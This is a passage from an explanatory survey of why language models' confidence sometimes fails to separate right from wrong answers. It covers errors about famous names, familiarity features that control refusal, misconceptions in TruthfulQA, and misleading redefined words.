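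The researchers tested this on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They left out birthplaces because a city, a state and a country can all be acceptable answers, so the Obama and Chicago example is only an illustration.

To sort the errors, they ran each prompt again while blocking attention from the name, then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's results were similar.

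Associated errors resembled correct answers inside the model. In Llama, the name's representation was about equally strong for both, but up to 5% weaker for unassociated errors. Attention also carried about as much information from the name to the last token for associated errors as for correct answers. The similarity in attention is partly a result of the method, because the researchers sorted the errors using attention from the name. They did not use the strength of the name's representation to sort them.

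They then tested how well several signals separated correct answers from each type of error. The table gives the AUROC for each. The first three rows are probes, which the researchers trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
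| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia views of the person's page | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, the figures range from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the rest. A test of agreement over five sampled answers gave 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for the rest, so the model also repeats some of its associated errors when asked again. The probes and agreement still carried a little information about associated errors, while token probability carried almost none. The researchers did not test stated confidence.

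### A slight inversion in Mistral

Token probability is the only one of the models' own signals that fell below 0.5, at 0.457 for Mistral and 0.488 for Llama.

Cheang and colleagues report narrow ranges around both figures, entirely below 0.5, but these ranges only show variation between five random splits of the same data. Questions about other people would add uncertainty. Even if the calculation used every available answer, the margin of error would be about ±0.02. With that margin, Mistral's figure would still be below 0.5, but Llama's might not be.

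The way the researchers selected the errors may also have produced the inversion. They chose errors where blocking the name changed the output a great deal, which can happen only if the model had put much of its probability on a few answers that depend on the name. These errors therefore tend to be confident ones. The correct answers were not selected this way, and many of them must fall below the threshold, since the threshold is their own average. The test compares relatively confident errors with correct answers of all kinds.

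Associated errors, like the blond men in CelebA, can be identified only with the answer key, so combining them with the correct answers does not give an inverted region. A proper region would contain every answer, right or wrong, for which blocking the name changes the output by more than the threshold. Anyone with access to the model could determine which answers belong in it before grading. It would exclude correct answers that depend little on the name. If those tend to have lower token probabilities, excluding them would raise the AUROC above 0.457.

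### Why famous names are not an inverted region

Fame is easier to check in advance. The researchers sorted the people in their questions into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages, with these results for Llama:

| | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors are much more common for famous people, but so are correct answers. Trusting Llama more when the name is famous is therefore sensible on average.

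Token probability should also remain useful within the most-viewed group. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common each type is. Associated errors make up 14 of every 48 errors in this group. If the figures of 0.49 and 0.86 hold there, the combined AUROC is (14 × 0.49 + 34 × 0.86) ÷ 48, or about 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the least-viewed group. Token probability works less well on famous names, but associated errors would have to make up about 97% of all errors before the AUROC fell to 0.5.

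Associated errors are harder to filter out by confidence. Suppose a confidence gate removed every unassociated error and accepted every other answer. Out of 100 questions about the most-viewed people, it would accept 66 answers, of which 52 would be correct and 14 would be associated errors. Accuracy would rise from 52% to 79%, but raising the threshold further would remove correct answers and associated errors at about the same rate, because token probability hardly separates them. For the least-viewed people, the same gate would accept only one error per 100 questions. Cheang and colleagues point out that if people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors could be a substantial part of the errors that users see.

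### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model could avoid some of these errors by declining to answer when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. But research suggests that whether a model answers depends largely on whether the name is familiar, which it can be even if the model hasn't learned the fact.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost exclusively on known names, and another on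 unknown ones. The known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, they changed the features' strength while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was asked 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller average effect, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but the altered model gave false details about him.

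Strengthening the unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the middle and upper layers, even for names the model normally recognized, while strengthening the known-name feature increased it. Recognition therefore affects recall by changing how much information about the name reaches the point where the model produces its answer.

Anthropic's research on Claude points to a similar mechanism. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. IBM's article on the research, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, describes a test in which Claude first declined to answer a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but began to make things up when the researchers artificially activated signals of familiarity. The article adds that such signals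 sometimes override the refusal when they should not.

These experiments suggest how a famous name can lead a model to give a wrong fact associated with that name. Recognising the name switches off refusal for any question about the person, even when the model never learned the answer. The model then gives whatever is most strongly linked to the name. This explanation is still partly an inference, because the steering tests made unknown names seem familiar, whereas the difficult cases in practice involve familiar names with a missing or weakly learned fact. The tests also measured only whether the model answered, not how confident it was.

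Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, repeated the steering test on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, with questions in Polish about athletes. Shifting the activations in one layer away from familiarity raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them towards familiarity lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. Random shifts of the same size never caused a refusal and often made the output incoherent. Each group had only 42 names, and Brzezinka calculated the direction of the shift from the same names.

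The largest models from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never declined in 1,600 answers each, even though their activations carried information about whether a name was familiar. Probes on those activations distinguished real names from invented ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93.

Models that sometimes decline to answer can still make up facts about unfamiliar names. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented people, companies, places and stars, with 200 prompts for each of 15 kinds of fact. One model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. For some kinds of fact, such as the country of a landmark, a single linear formula works well for turning a model's representation of the subject into that of the answer. The better the formula worked for a kind of fact, the more often the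 models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. A familiar type of question may encourage an answer even when the name is unfamiliar, but the researchers found only a correlation and did not measure confidence.

### Fame and stated confidence

Stated confidence also appears to rise somewhat with the fame of the subject. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models 200 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes Wikipedia page views for each question's subject. Half the questions were about the most-viewed subjects and half about the least-viewed. Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. The model reasoned about the question, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

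The rank correlation between page views and confidence was 0.305 across both halves, but −0.005 within the obscure half. Jeripity Venkata describes the relation as a step: models tend to give a confidence of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones, without finer distinctions inside each half. The design exaggerates this pattern. Choosing only the two extremes makes the overall correlation larger, and there is less room for a correlation among subjects that are all obscure.

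Confidence was weakly related to whether the model knew the particular fact. Earlier tests of five model families had recorded whether the model could answer each question without the misleading document. Within the obscure half, confidence had a correlation of 0.134 with having known the answer, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The next table covers both halves together, for models running without a separate reasoning mode.

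| Model | Correlation of confidence with fame | Correlation of confidence with having known the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the confidence GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama express partly reflects how famous the subject is. The gaps between the table's columns are only a rough guide to this, because page views can take many values while having known the answer is a yes or no, which affects how large a correlation can get. Fame competes with actual knowledge as an influence on confidence, but both correlations are positive for every model.

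The paper does describe one reversal. In six of the eight models, lower confidence went with accepting the document's false answer, as it should, but for Claude the correlation was close to zero. Jeripity Venkata explains this as two opposite patterns cancelling out, because Claude often accepted the false answer with high confidence when told to rely on its own knowledge. But on obscure questions, with that instruction included, Claude's correlation was −0.587, so higher confidence usually went with rejecting the false answer.

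A different part of the design may explain the near-zero figure. In a third of the trials, the models had to answer only from the document and rate their confidence in it, so they accepted its answer almost every time. Counting these trials as confident errors would hide a sound relation between confidence and accuracy in the other trials. The published figures therefore do not show that Claude's confidence was inverted.

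### Surnames that predict a birthplace

In ordinary models, researchers can only estimate how strong an association is. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the strength by training models on invented people. They created 20,000 profiles with six attributes each: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. Each surname had a matching value for an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. A person received the value that matched their surname with probability ρ, and otherwise received one drawn at random from all the possibilities. At ρ = 0 the surname is useless as a clue, and at ρ = 0.9 the matching value is correct for slightly more than 90% of people.

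Small models similar to GPT-2 learned 10,000 of the profiles from text that described each person in 50 different ways. The researchers then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 of these people and of 2,000 invented counterparts whose names differed only in the middle name. Every answer about a counterpart counted as a hallucination. Several signals based on token probability, attention and probes separated the two groups well at ρ = 0, but all became much worse as ρ rose. The results were similar when the researchers taught the profiles to SmolLM2-1.7B, which had already been trained on ordinary text.

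This failure happens because a model can answer confidently about someone it has never encountered when surnames are strong clues to birthplaces. That confidence looks much like the confidence that comes from remembering a profile. If surnames and birthplaces are unrelated, the model has no basis for an answer about an unfamiliar person, and its probabilities spread out.

But high confidence in such a case may be justified. If ρ is 0.9 and the birthplace of a new, existing person follows the same rule, a guess from the surname would be right just over 90% of the time, so 90% confidence would be well calibrated. The errors would fall on the people who don't fit the pattern, as with the calibrated model that never recognises a blond man. The guess counts as a hallucination in the experiment because the person in the question does not exist. That is a fair test of whether a model can detect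 that it has no information about someone, but it does not show that more confident answers are more likely to be wrong.

#### The mathematical argument

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from those of known points, giving more weight to similar ones. In their setup, each question is a point on a high-dimensional sphere and each answer is a label, +1 or −1. On a fraction of roughly ρ of the sphere, a point's location predicts its label 99% of the time. On the rest, labels are random, so a model can only memorise them.

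The sign of the prediction f(x) is the answer, and its size |f(x)| is the confidence. A detector flags an answer as a hallucination when |f(x)| is below a threshold τ. It should accept points the model saw in training, but not every unseen point in the predictable area.

If the method penalises complicated functions, f(x) approaches the average label at each location, which is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 or −0.98 in the predictable area and 0 in the random area. The detector then rejects memorised points in the random area and accepts unseen points in the predictable area. If similarity instead falls off so quickly that each training point affects only itself, the detector works, but the model has learned nothing general.

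The main theorem covers a case between these extremes, called benign overfitting, in which the function fits every training label exactly and still predicts new points well. As the training data grow, confidence on unseen points in the predictable area still approaches 0.98, so these points eventually pass any fixed threshold below 0.98. The researchers connect the theorem to language models through very wide neural networks, which behave like kernel regression under certain approximations.

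A confidence of 0.98 on this scale corresponds to being right 99% of the time, and answers for new points in that area are right exactly that often. The theorem therefore shows that a model that generalises from strong patterns will be confident about inputs it has never seen, but not that this confidence is too high, let alone inverted.

#### Co-occurrence in real questions

The researchers looked for the same effect in existing models using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how closely the things named in the question are linked to those named in the answer on Wikipedia, by dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They sorted the answers into five buckets, from the weakest link to the strongest.

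Stated confidence and agreement both rose with the strength of the link. But these averages seem to include correct answers as well as errors, and strongly linked answers may be right more often, in which case a good confidence signal would also rise. The better evidence comes from the two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers grouped these models' answers by link strength and checked how well several signals separated right answers from wrong ones within each group. Every signal got worse as the link grew stronger, and most were "barely above random" in the group with the strongest links. The researchers did not run these tests on GPT-5 or DeepSeek.

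Unlike the category of associated errors, a co-occurrence bucket can be a region in the strict sense, because it depends on the question and the model's answer but not on the correct answer. In the top bucket, confidence is nearly uninformative about accuracy, but it does not run opposite to it. Evaluators can measure co-occurrence in advance, so they could also use it to choose which questions to test.

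One example suggests that the error can come from something other than the name. One SimpleQA question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery. The link between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is about eight times as strong as its link to the right one (0.0785 against 0.0099), while Adve's own name has almost no measured link to either (0.0006 and 0.0002). The model probably relied on her profession more than her name, which makes this error closer to the misleading cues in photographs than to the Obama and Chicago example.

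### Training models to refuse

If developers can't detect these errors with a confidence signal, they might try to train the model not to make them. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 unassociated errors, which they replaced with refusals. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors before fine-tuning. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%).

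When trained on associated errors instead, the model still refused only 33% of new questions of that type. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's activations. Unassociated errors produce similar activations because the model adds little information about the name, so it can learn to recognise them as a group. With associated errors, the activations vary with the name, as they do for correct answers, so there is no common pattern for the model to learn.

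Refusal training can still improve accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose the rates from training on unassociated errors apply to the most-viewed people in the earlier table. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer about 37 correctly and make 10 associated errors and 6 unassociated ones. Accuracy among its answers would rise from 52% to 69%, but it would give 15 fewer correct answers. Associated errors would make up 62% of all errors, up from 29%.

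In the experiments with invented people, Wang and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" about people who were not in the profiles. As the link between surnames and attributes grew stronger, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about people they had learned. Increasing model size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

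However, nearly all of the lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals. The models rarely gave a wrong answer about a person they had learned about, even when the surname was a strong clue. Strong associations did make it harder for them to distinguish these people from ones they had not learned about. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the explanation of why such errors are hard to detect than for the Obama and Chicago example, in which an association overrides a fact that is common in the training data.

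Refusals can also make a confidence signal look inverted when it isn't. In Brzezinka's study, a familiarity probe seemed to predict errors backwards in Gemma-4-12B, with an AUROC of 0.409. The language model that graded the answers had marked about 88% of the refusals as correct, and most refusals concerned unfamiliar names, so low familiarity appeared to go with correct answers. Without the refusals, 149 names remained, and Gemma was mostly right about only 13 of them, which Brzezinka considers too few to estimate an AUROC in either direction.

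## Popular misconceptions and familiar word meanings

A wrong answer can also be familiar because many people believe it. People's confidence tends to run opposite to accuracy on questions that most of them get wrong. Psychologists established this long before anyone measured a language model's confidence.

### Confidence follows the common answer

In the 1970s the psychologist Asher Koriat showed people pairs of words from languages they didn't know, such as "chou" and "mei", and asked which meant "beautiful" and which "ugly". They guessed right 58% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 54% at the lowest confidence rating to 66% at the highest, although they had no knowledge that could tell them which guesses were right. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) explains this by the "consensuality principle", which says that confidence depends on how many other people would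 give the same answer, and the common answer is usually right. Koriat had tested this in a second study with many word pairs that most people get wrong. Among those pairs, the ones with more correct guesses had lower average confidence (a correlation of −0.43).

In the 2008 experiment, 41 psychology students at the University of Haifa answered 105 general-knowledge questions with two options each and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat deliberately included questions that tend to mislead people. He then sorted the questions by whether at least 28 of the 41 students had chosen the same option, which is more agreement than chance would normally produce.

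| Questions | Number | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 35 | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | +0.04 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | −0.24 |

The correlation is gamma, averaged over students. Like AUROC, gamma compares each student's right answers with their wrong ones in pairs, but it ignores pairs with equal confidence. A gamma of −0.24 means the wrong answer had the higher confidence in 62% of the remaining pairs, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.38 on those pairs.

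On the 13 questions that most students got wrong, the students were heavily overconfident, with average confidence of 69.2% and accuracy of 22.9%. Their confidence was also inverted, since 29 of 39 students were more confident in their wrong answers to these questions than in their right ones. The inversion was fairly shallow, with confidence only 4.8 points higher for wrong answers. Koriat matched these questions with 13 others that similar majorities got right, and on those, confidence was 15.8 points higher for right answers.

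Koriat proposes that two cues, speed and consistency, could produce this pattern. Students chose the common answer faster than the uncommon one, whether or not it was right, and they were more confident in their fast answers on all three kinds of question. When they answered the whole set a second time, they were more likely to repeat a common answer than an uncommon one. This consistency is close to what agreement measures in a language model.

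In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) analysed 16 experiments with two-choice questions from several fields. Confidence tracked accuracy on items that people got right more than half the time, but on the rest, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. The theorem of Jones and colleagues about confidence thresholds has the same dividing line of one half. Combining people's judgements doesn't remove the problem if the more confident person decides. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) simulated pairs that worked this way and found that they outperformed their better member on questions that most people get right, but not on questions that most people get wrong.

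Nobody can pick out the 13 misleading questions without the answer key, so they are not an inverted region in the strict sense. A poll would show which questions have a clear majority answer, but the majority was right on 35 of the 48 such questions in the 2008 experiment, so someone who knew only the poll results would do well to trust the majority.

### Remembering words that were never there

Memory experiments can produce similar reversals. Roediger and DeSoto (2014), in *Confidence and memory*, had people study lists of words from various categories, but left out the five words that people name most often for each category. A list of birds, for instance, might omit "robin". The participants then judged whether words had appeared in the lists and rated their confidence. For words they had studied, higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy. For the omitted words, the correlation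 was negative, but only under some methods of analysis.

Roediger and DeSoto attribute the reversal to similarity between the unstudied words and the studied ones. An unstudied word that fits the category well feels as though it was on the list, so people can be confident when they wrongly remember it. *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events* describes two further experiments in which correlations for unstudied words from studied categories were zero or negative, again depending partly on the analysis.

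Koriat cites a clearer case from Brewer and Sampaio, who tested memory for sentences that invite a false inference. In related work, people who read that an absentminded professor "didn't have his car keys" might recall that he forgot them. For such sentences gamma was −0.44, compared with +0.26 for ordinary ones. On a scale of 1 to 7, average confidence was 5.8 for wrong judgements and 5.0 for right ones. These materials are unusual, however. Roediger, Wixted and Desoto review the wider evidence in *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* and find both positive and zero correlations, with negative ones possible in certain circumstances.

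### How text prediction can reproduce a common belief

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including their mistakes. The first stage of training rewards a model for giving high probability to the words that come next, whether or not they are true. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood on the training distribution. They contrast this with GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123, which it gave because it had learned multiplication badly. A model that learns the training text better should make fewer errors like that one but produce more imitative falsehoods.

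The same reasoning predicts the model's confidence. Suppose five questions each have two possible answers, one of which is a popular belief. The popular answers appear in 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the texts about their respective questions. A model that reproduces these shares picks the popular answer on all but the first question, with token probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the popular belief is false every time, the model is right only on the first question, where its confidence is tied for lowest, and the AUROC is 0.125. If the belief is true every time, the probabilities are the same but the AUROC is 0.875.

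This is Koriat's pattern, with texts in place of students. It applies most directly to token probability, but also to agreement between sampled answers, because a model will often draw its most probable answer again. It is less certain to apply to stated confidence, which the model produces separately. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) provides some evidence that popularity affects confidence in errors. It found that confidence in wrong answers generally rose with the popularity of the question–answer pair, and that the link was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models.

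### TruthfulQA and larger models

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to provoke imitative falsehoods. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, for example, GPT-3 replied that it can help. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they learned to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model. This selection partly explains GPT-3's low score. Choosing questions because a model fails them can also make the model look more overconfident than it usually is.

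The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A human participant with internet access scored 94%. Within each family of models, the largest generally did worse than the smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

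"No comment" counted as truthful, so smaller models could have scored higher by giving empty answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where empty answers were not an option. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but did not involve misconceptions. Their worse results on the original questions therefore seem to come from the misconceptions rather than the questions' wording.

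TruthfulQA measured truthfulness, not confidence. Its multiple-choice version came closest to measuring confidence, because a model's score was the share of probability it gave to the true answers in a list of true and false ones. No model did significantly better than random guessing. This shows that models often gave probability to false answers, but it doesn't show whether a model's more confident answers were more likely to be wrong.

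The trend with size has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 note on a revised version of the test, reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. High scores are hard to interpret, though, because the answer options contain clues. *Gaming TruthfulQA* describes a simple decision tree that could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The revised version removes the weaknesses this tree exploited. However, *Judging by the cover* reports that six surface features of the answers, such as length and amount of hedging, identify the true answer 68.9% of the time when there are two options.

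### Confidence on questions about misconceptions

Two studies from 2026 recorded confidence on TruthfulQA. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, had five models write their own answers, which avoids the clues in the answer options. The study compared three measures of confidence: the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), for which a model judges an answer it has already given. The table shows the AUROC of each.

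| Model | Probability of the answer | Adjusted for length | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.479 | 0.527 | 0.708 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.627 | 0.692 | 0.509 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.568 | 0.635 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.551 | 0.614 | 0.712 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.570 | 0.565 | 0.572 |

Only GPT-4.1's answer probability falls below 0.5. The model got about 72% of the 817 questions right, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.04, so the figure is consistent with no relation between confidence and accuracy. Adjusting for length also raises the figure above 0.5, which suggests that the result is partly due to longer answers having lower total probability.

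P(True) worked much better for GPT-4.1, and better than on the academic questions of MMLU, where its AUROC was 0.622. In one example, GPT-4.1 was asked which US state grows the most peaches. Three of its four sampled answers correctly named California, and one named Georgia, a popular mistake. When it judged the answers one at a time, it gave the Georgia answer a P(True) of 0.42 and the California answers 0.98 or 0.99. A model can evidently produce a misconception and still rate it lower than the correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B shows the opposite pattern, in which answer probability is informative and P(True) is not, so the better signal for one model may be useless for another. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the answers for all five models, which could have introduced errors.

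Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested the stated confidence of eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Shen used a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and discovered that the correct option always came first, so a program that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. After shuffling the options, Shen got AUROCs between 0.468 and 0.640, compared with 0.492 to 0.655 on school science questions. Four models fell below 0.5 on TruthfulQA and one on science, all by 0.032 or less.

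The misconceptions had a much larger effect on overconfidence than on AUROC. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy was 73% on the science questions and 41% on TruthfulQA. Its calibration error rose from 0.22 to 0.54, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.544 to 0.527. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination of model and test, so these models mostly reported high confidence whatever the question. This leaves little variation in confidence to produce a strong inversion.

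Neither study includes the strongest models of 2026. On ordinary trivia, some newer models' stated confidence can rank correct answers above wrong ones very well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. The test had only 99 questions, and each model made fewer than ten errors.

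### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

A word's common meaning can mislead a model in the same way a common belief can. In a game forum, a "tank" may be a player who absorbs damage for the group. The usual sense of the word is right almost everywhere else and appears far more often in the model's training data.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected early examples through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They classed four of the 11 winning tasks as "strong prior" tasks, in which the instructions conflict with something the model learned in training. In one of them, Memo Trap, the model has to complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". Models tended to write "fonder" instead. Another, Redefine, has 1,244 items, including one in which π is redefined as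 462 and the model has to give its first digit. The right answer is 4, but a model that ignores the new definition answers 3.

On Redefine, the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. The motivation for the task was that larger models might grow more confident in the usual definitions, but the results show only which option the models chose, not whether confidence separated right choices from wrong ones. Performance on some of the contest's tasks recovered in still larger models, and the best current models have almost no difficulty with Redefine. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found that GPT-6-astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of the items and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%.

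#### When the definition is missing

Wu and Xiao were mainly interested in what happens when a model never sees the definition. One contract in their study defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause will probably say that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that is not in the exhibit. A model can easily miss the definition in practice, because many systems search a long document and pass only a few passages to the model. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

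To control the meanings, the researchers created vocabularies for a fictional trading desk and restaurant group. The terms included common words with new meanings, invented words, and common words used normally. The models answered four-option questions about passages containing these terms, without being given the definitions. The researchers measured how consistently DeepSeek V4 Flash answered across ten samples and how confident it said it was.

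| Type of term | Errors, GPT-6-astra | Errors, DeepSeek | AUROC of DeepSeek's stated confidence (95% interval) | AUROC of DeepSeek's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined common words | 37% | 44% | 0.463 (0.376 to 0.554) | 0.557 |
| Invented words | 13% | 25% | 0.715 (0.637 to 0.785) | 0.641 |
| Words with their usual meaning | 4% | 15% | 0.644 (0.552 to 0.730) | 0.603 |

The figure of 0.463 is below 0.5, but its interval extends well above 0.5. Stated confidence gave little or no useful warning on redefined words, but the result is not enough to show that it was inverted. There were only 156 questions of this type, and if the true value is 0.463, excluding 0.5 would take roughly 900 similar questions.

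The contrast with invented words is more secure, since the two intervals don't overlap. An invented word is unfamiliar, like the name of an unknown person, which gives a model some indication that it lacks information, while a redefined word gives none. Asking again and taking the most common of the ten answers doesn't help much either, since that answer was still wrong for 65% of DeepSeek's initial errors on redefined words.

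Anyone with the whole document can also list the common words it redefines before grading any answers. These words therefore form a proper region, unlike Koriat's misleading questions and the blond men in CelebA. Stated confidence in that region was uninformative, at least for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Different models tended to fail on the same questions. DeepSeek missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. Wu and Xiao predicted the errors with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by checking how little probability it gave to the correct option. This predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.848. The method requires the answer key, so it can help evaluators find hard questions but cannot warn users. It also worked when words had their usual meaning, which suggests that it detects difficult questions in general.

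#### Supplying the definition

Adding the source's definition of each term to the prompt raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the full set of 761 invented-vocabulary questions from 70% to 97%. It corrected 209 answers and introduced 6 new errors. When the researchers instead asked DeepSeek to explain each term from its own knowledge and then gave it that explanation, accuracy reached only 71%, because 86 corrections came with 79 new errors.

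Confidence may improve along with accuracy. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a confidence score with each answer. When Jev received a short explanation based on the source, the score's AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.815 on the invented vocabulary and from 0.636 to 0.868 on contracts. The explanations also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the remaining errors may simply have been easier to detect.

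Definitions helped less in real contracts. They raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy on 1,500 questions from 79% to 84%, correcting 163 of 320 errors but introducing 83 new ones. Some contract definitions refer to other parts of the document, which the model still didn't have.

Models drafted most of the questions and answer keys, so some of the remaining errors may be faults in the questions. When two other models checked 20 questions from each source, both agreed with the answer key on 18 of the 20 about the invented vocabulary but only 13 of the 20 about contracts. Wu and Xiao designed the questions to depend on definitions, so the error rates do not measure how often users encounter the problem.

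### Which misconceptions post-training leaves

One could reply to much of this evidence that developers have already dealt with popular myths. After a model has learned to predict text, post-training uses selected examples and ratings of its answers to make it a better assistant. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate text was a more promising remedy than making them larger. A model that has learned to reject the myth about seven years of bad luck should no longer be confident in it. In the example with five questions, enough correction makes the true answer the probable one, and higher confidence then goes with higher accuracy.

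GPT-4.1's ability to mark down the Georgia answer and the reversal of the size trend on TruthfulQA both support this reply, but only indirectly, because neither result compares the same model before and after post-training. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, and its myths are among those developers are most likely to have corrected.

Less famous errors may persist. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, the models still gave wrong answers about the historical origin of the ambulance and the identity of a boxer, and they repeated some of these errors in every sample. But the models' stated confidence separated most errors from correct answers in that test, so an uncorrected misconception isn't necessarily stated with high confidence. Mistaken beliefs that depend on place or time are also likely to persist. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extended TruthfulQA beyond English,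 found that models answered questions about universal knowledge better than questions whose answers depend on context or date.

Errors about locally defined words are harder to correct in advance, because the ordinary meaning is usually right. A model trained to doubt the usual sense of "trademark" would do worse on most contracts. GPT-6-astra follows a stated redefinition almost perfectly, but it got more than a third of the questions about redefined words wrong when the definition was missing. To guard against these errors, a system could check whether the document defines a word before accepting the model's answer, however confident the model is.

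## Giving the same wrong answer every time

When a model's most probable answer is wrong, asking again usually produces the same mistake. This is a problem for methods that treat agreement among repeated answers as evidence that the answer is right. Many systems sample several answers and use the most common one as their final answer. They do this because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that can work out the answer will keep arriving at it, while a model that is guessing will give a different answer each time.

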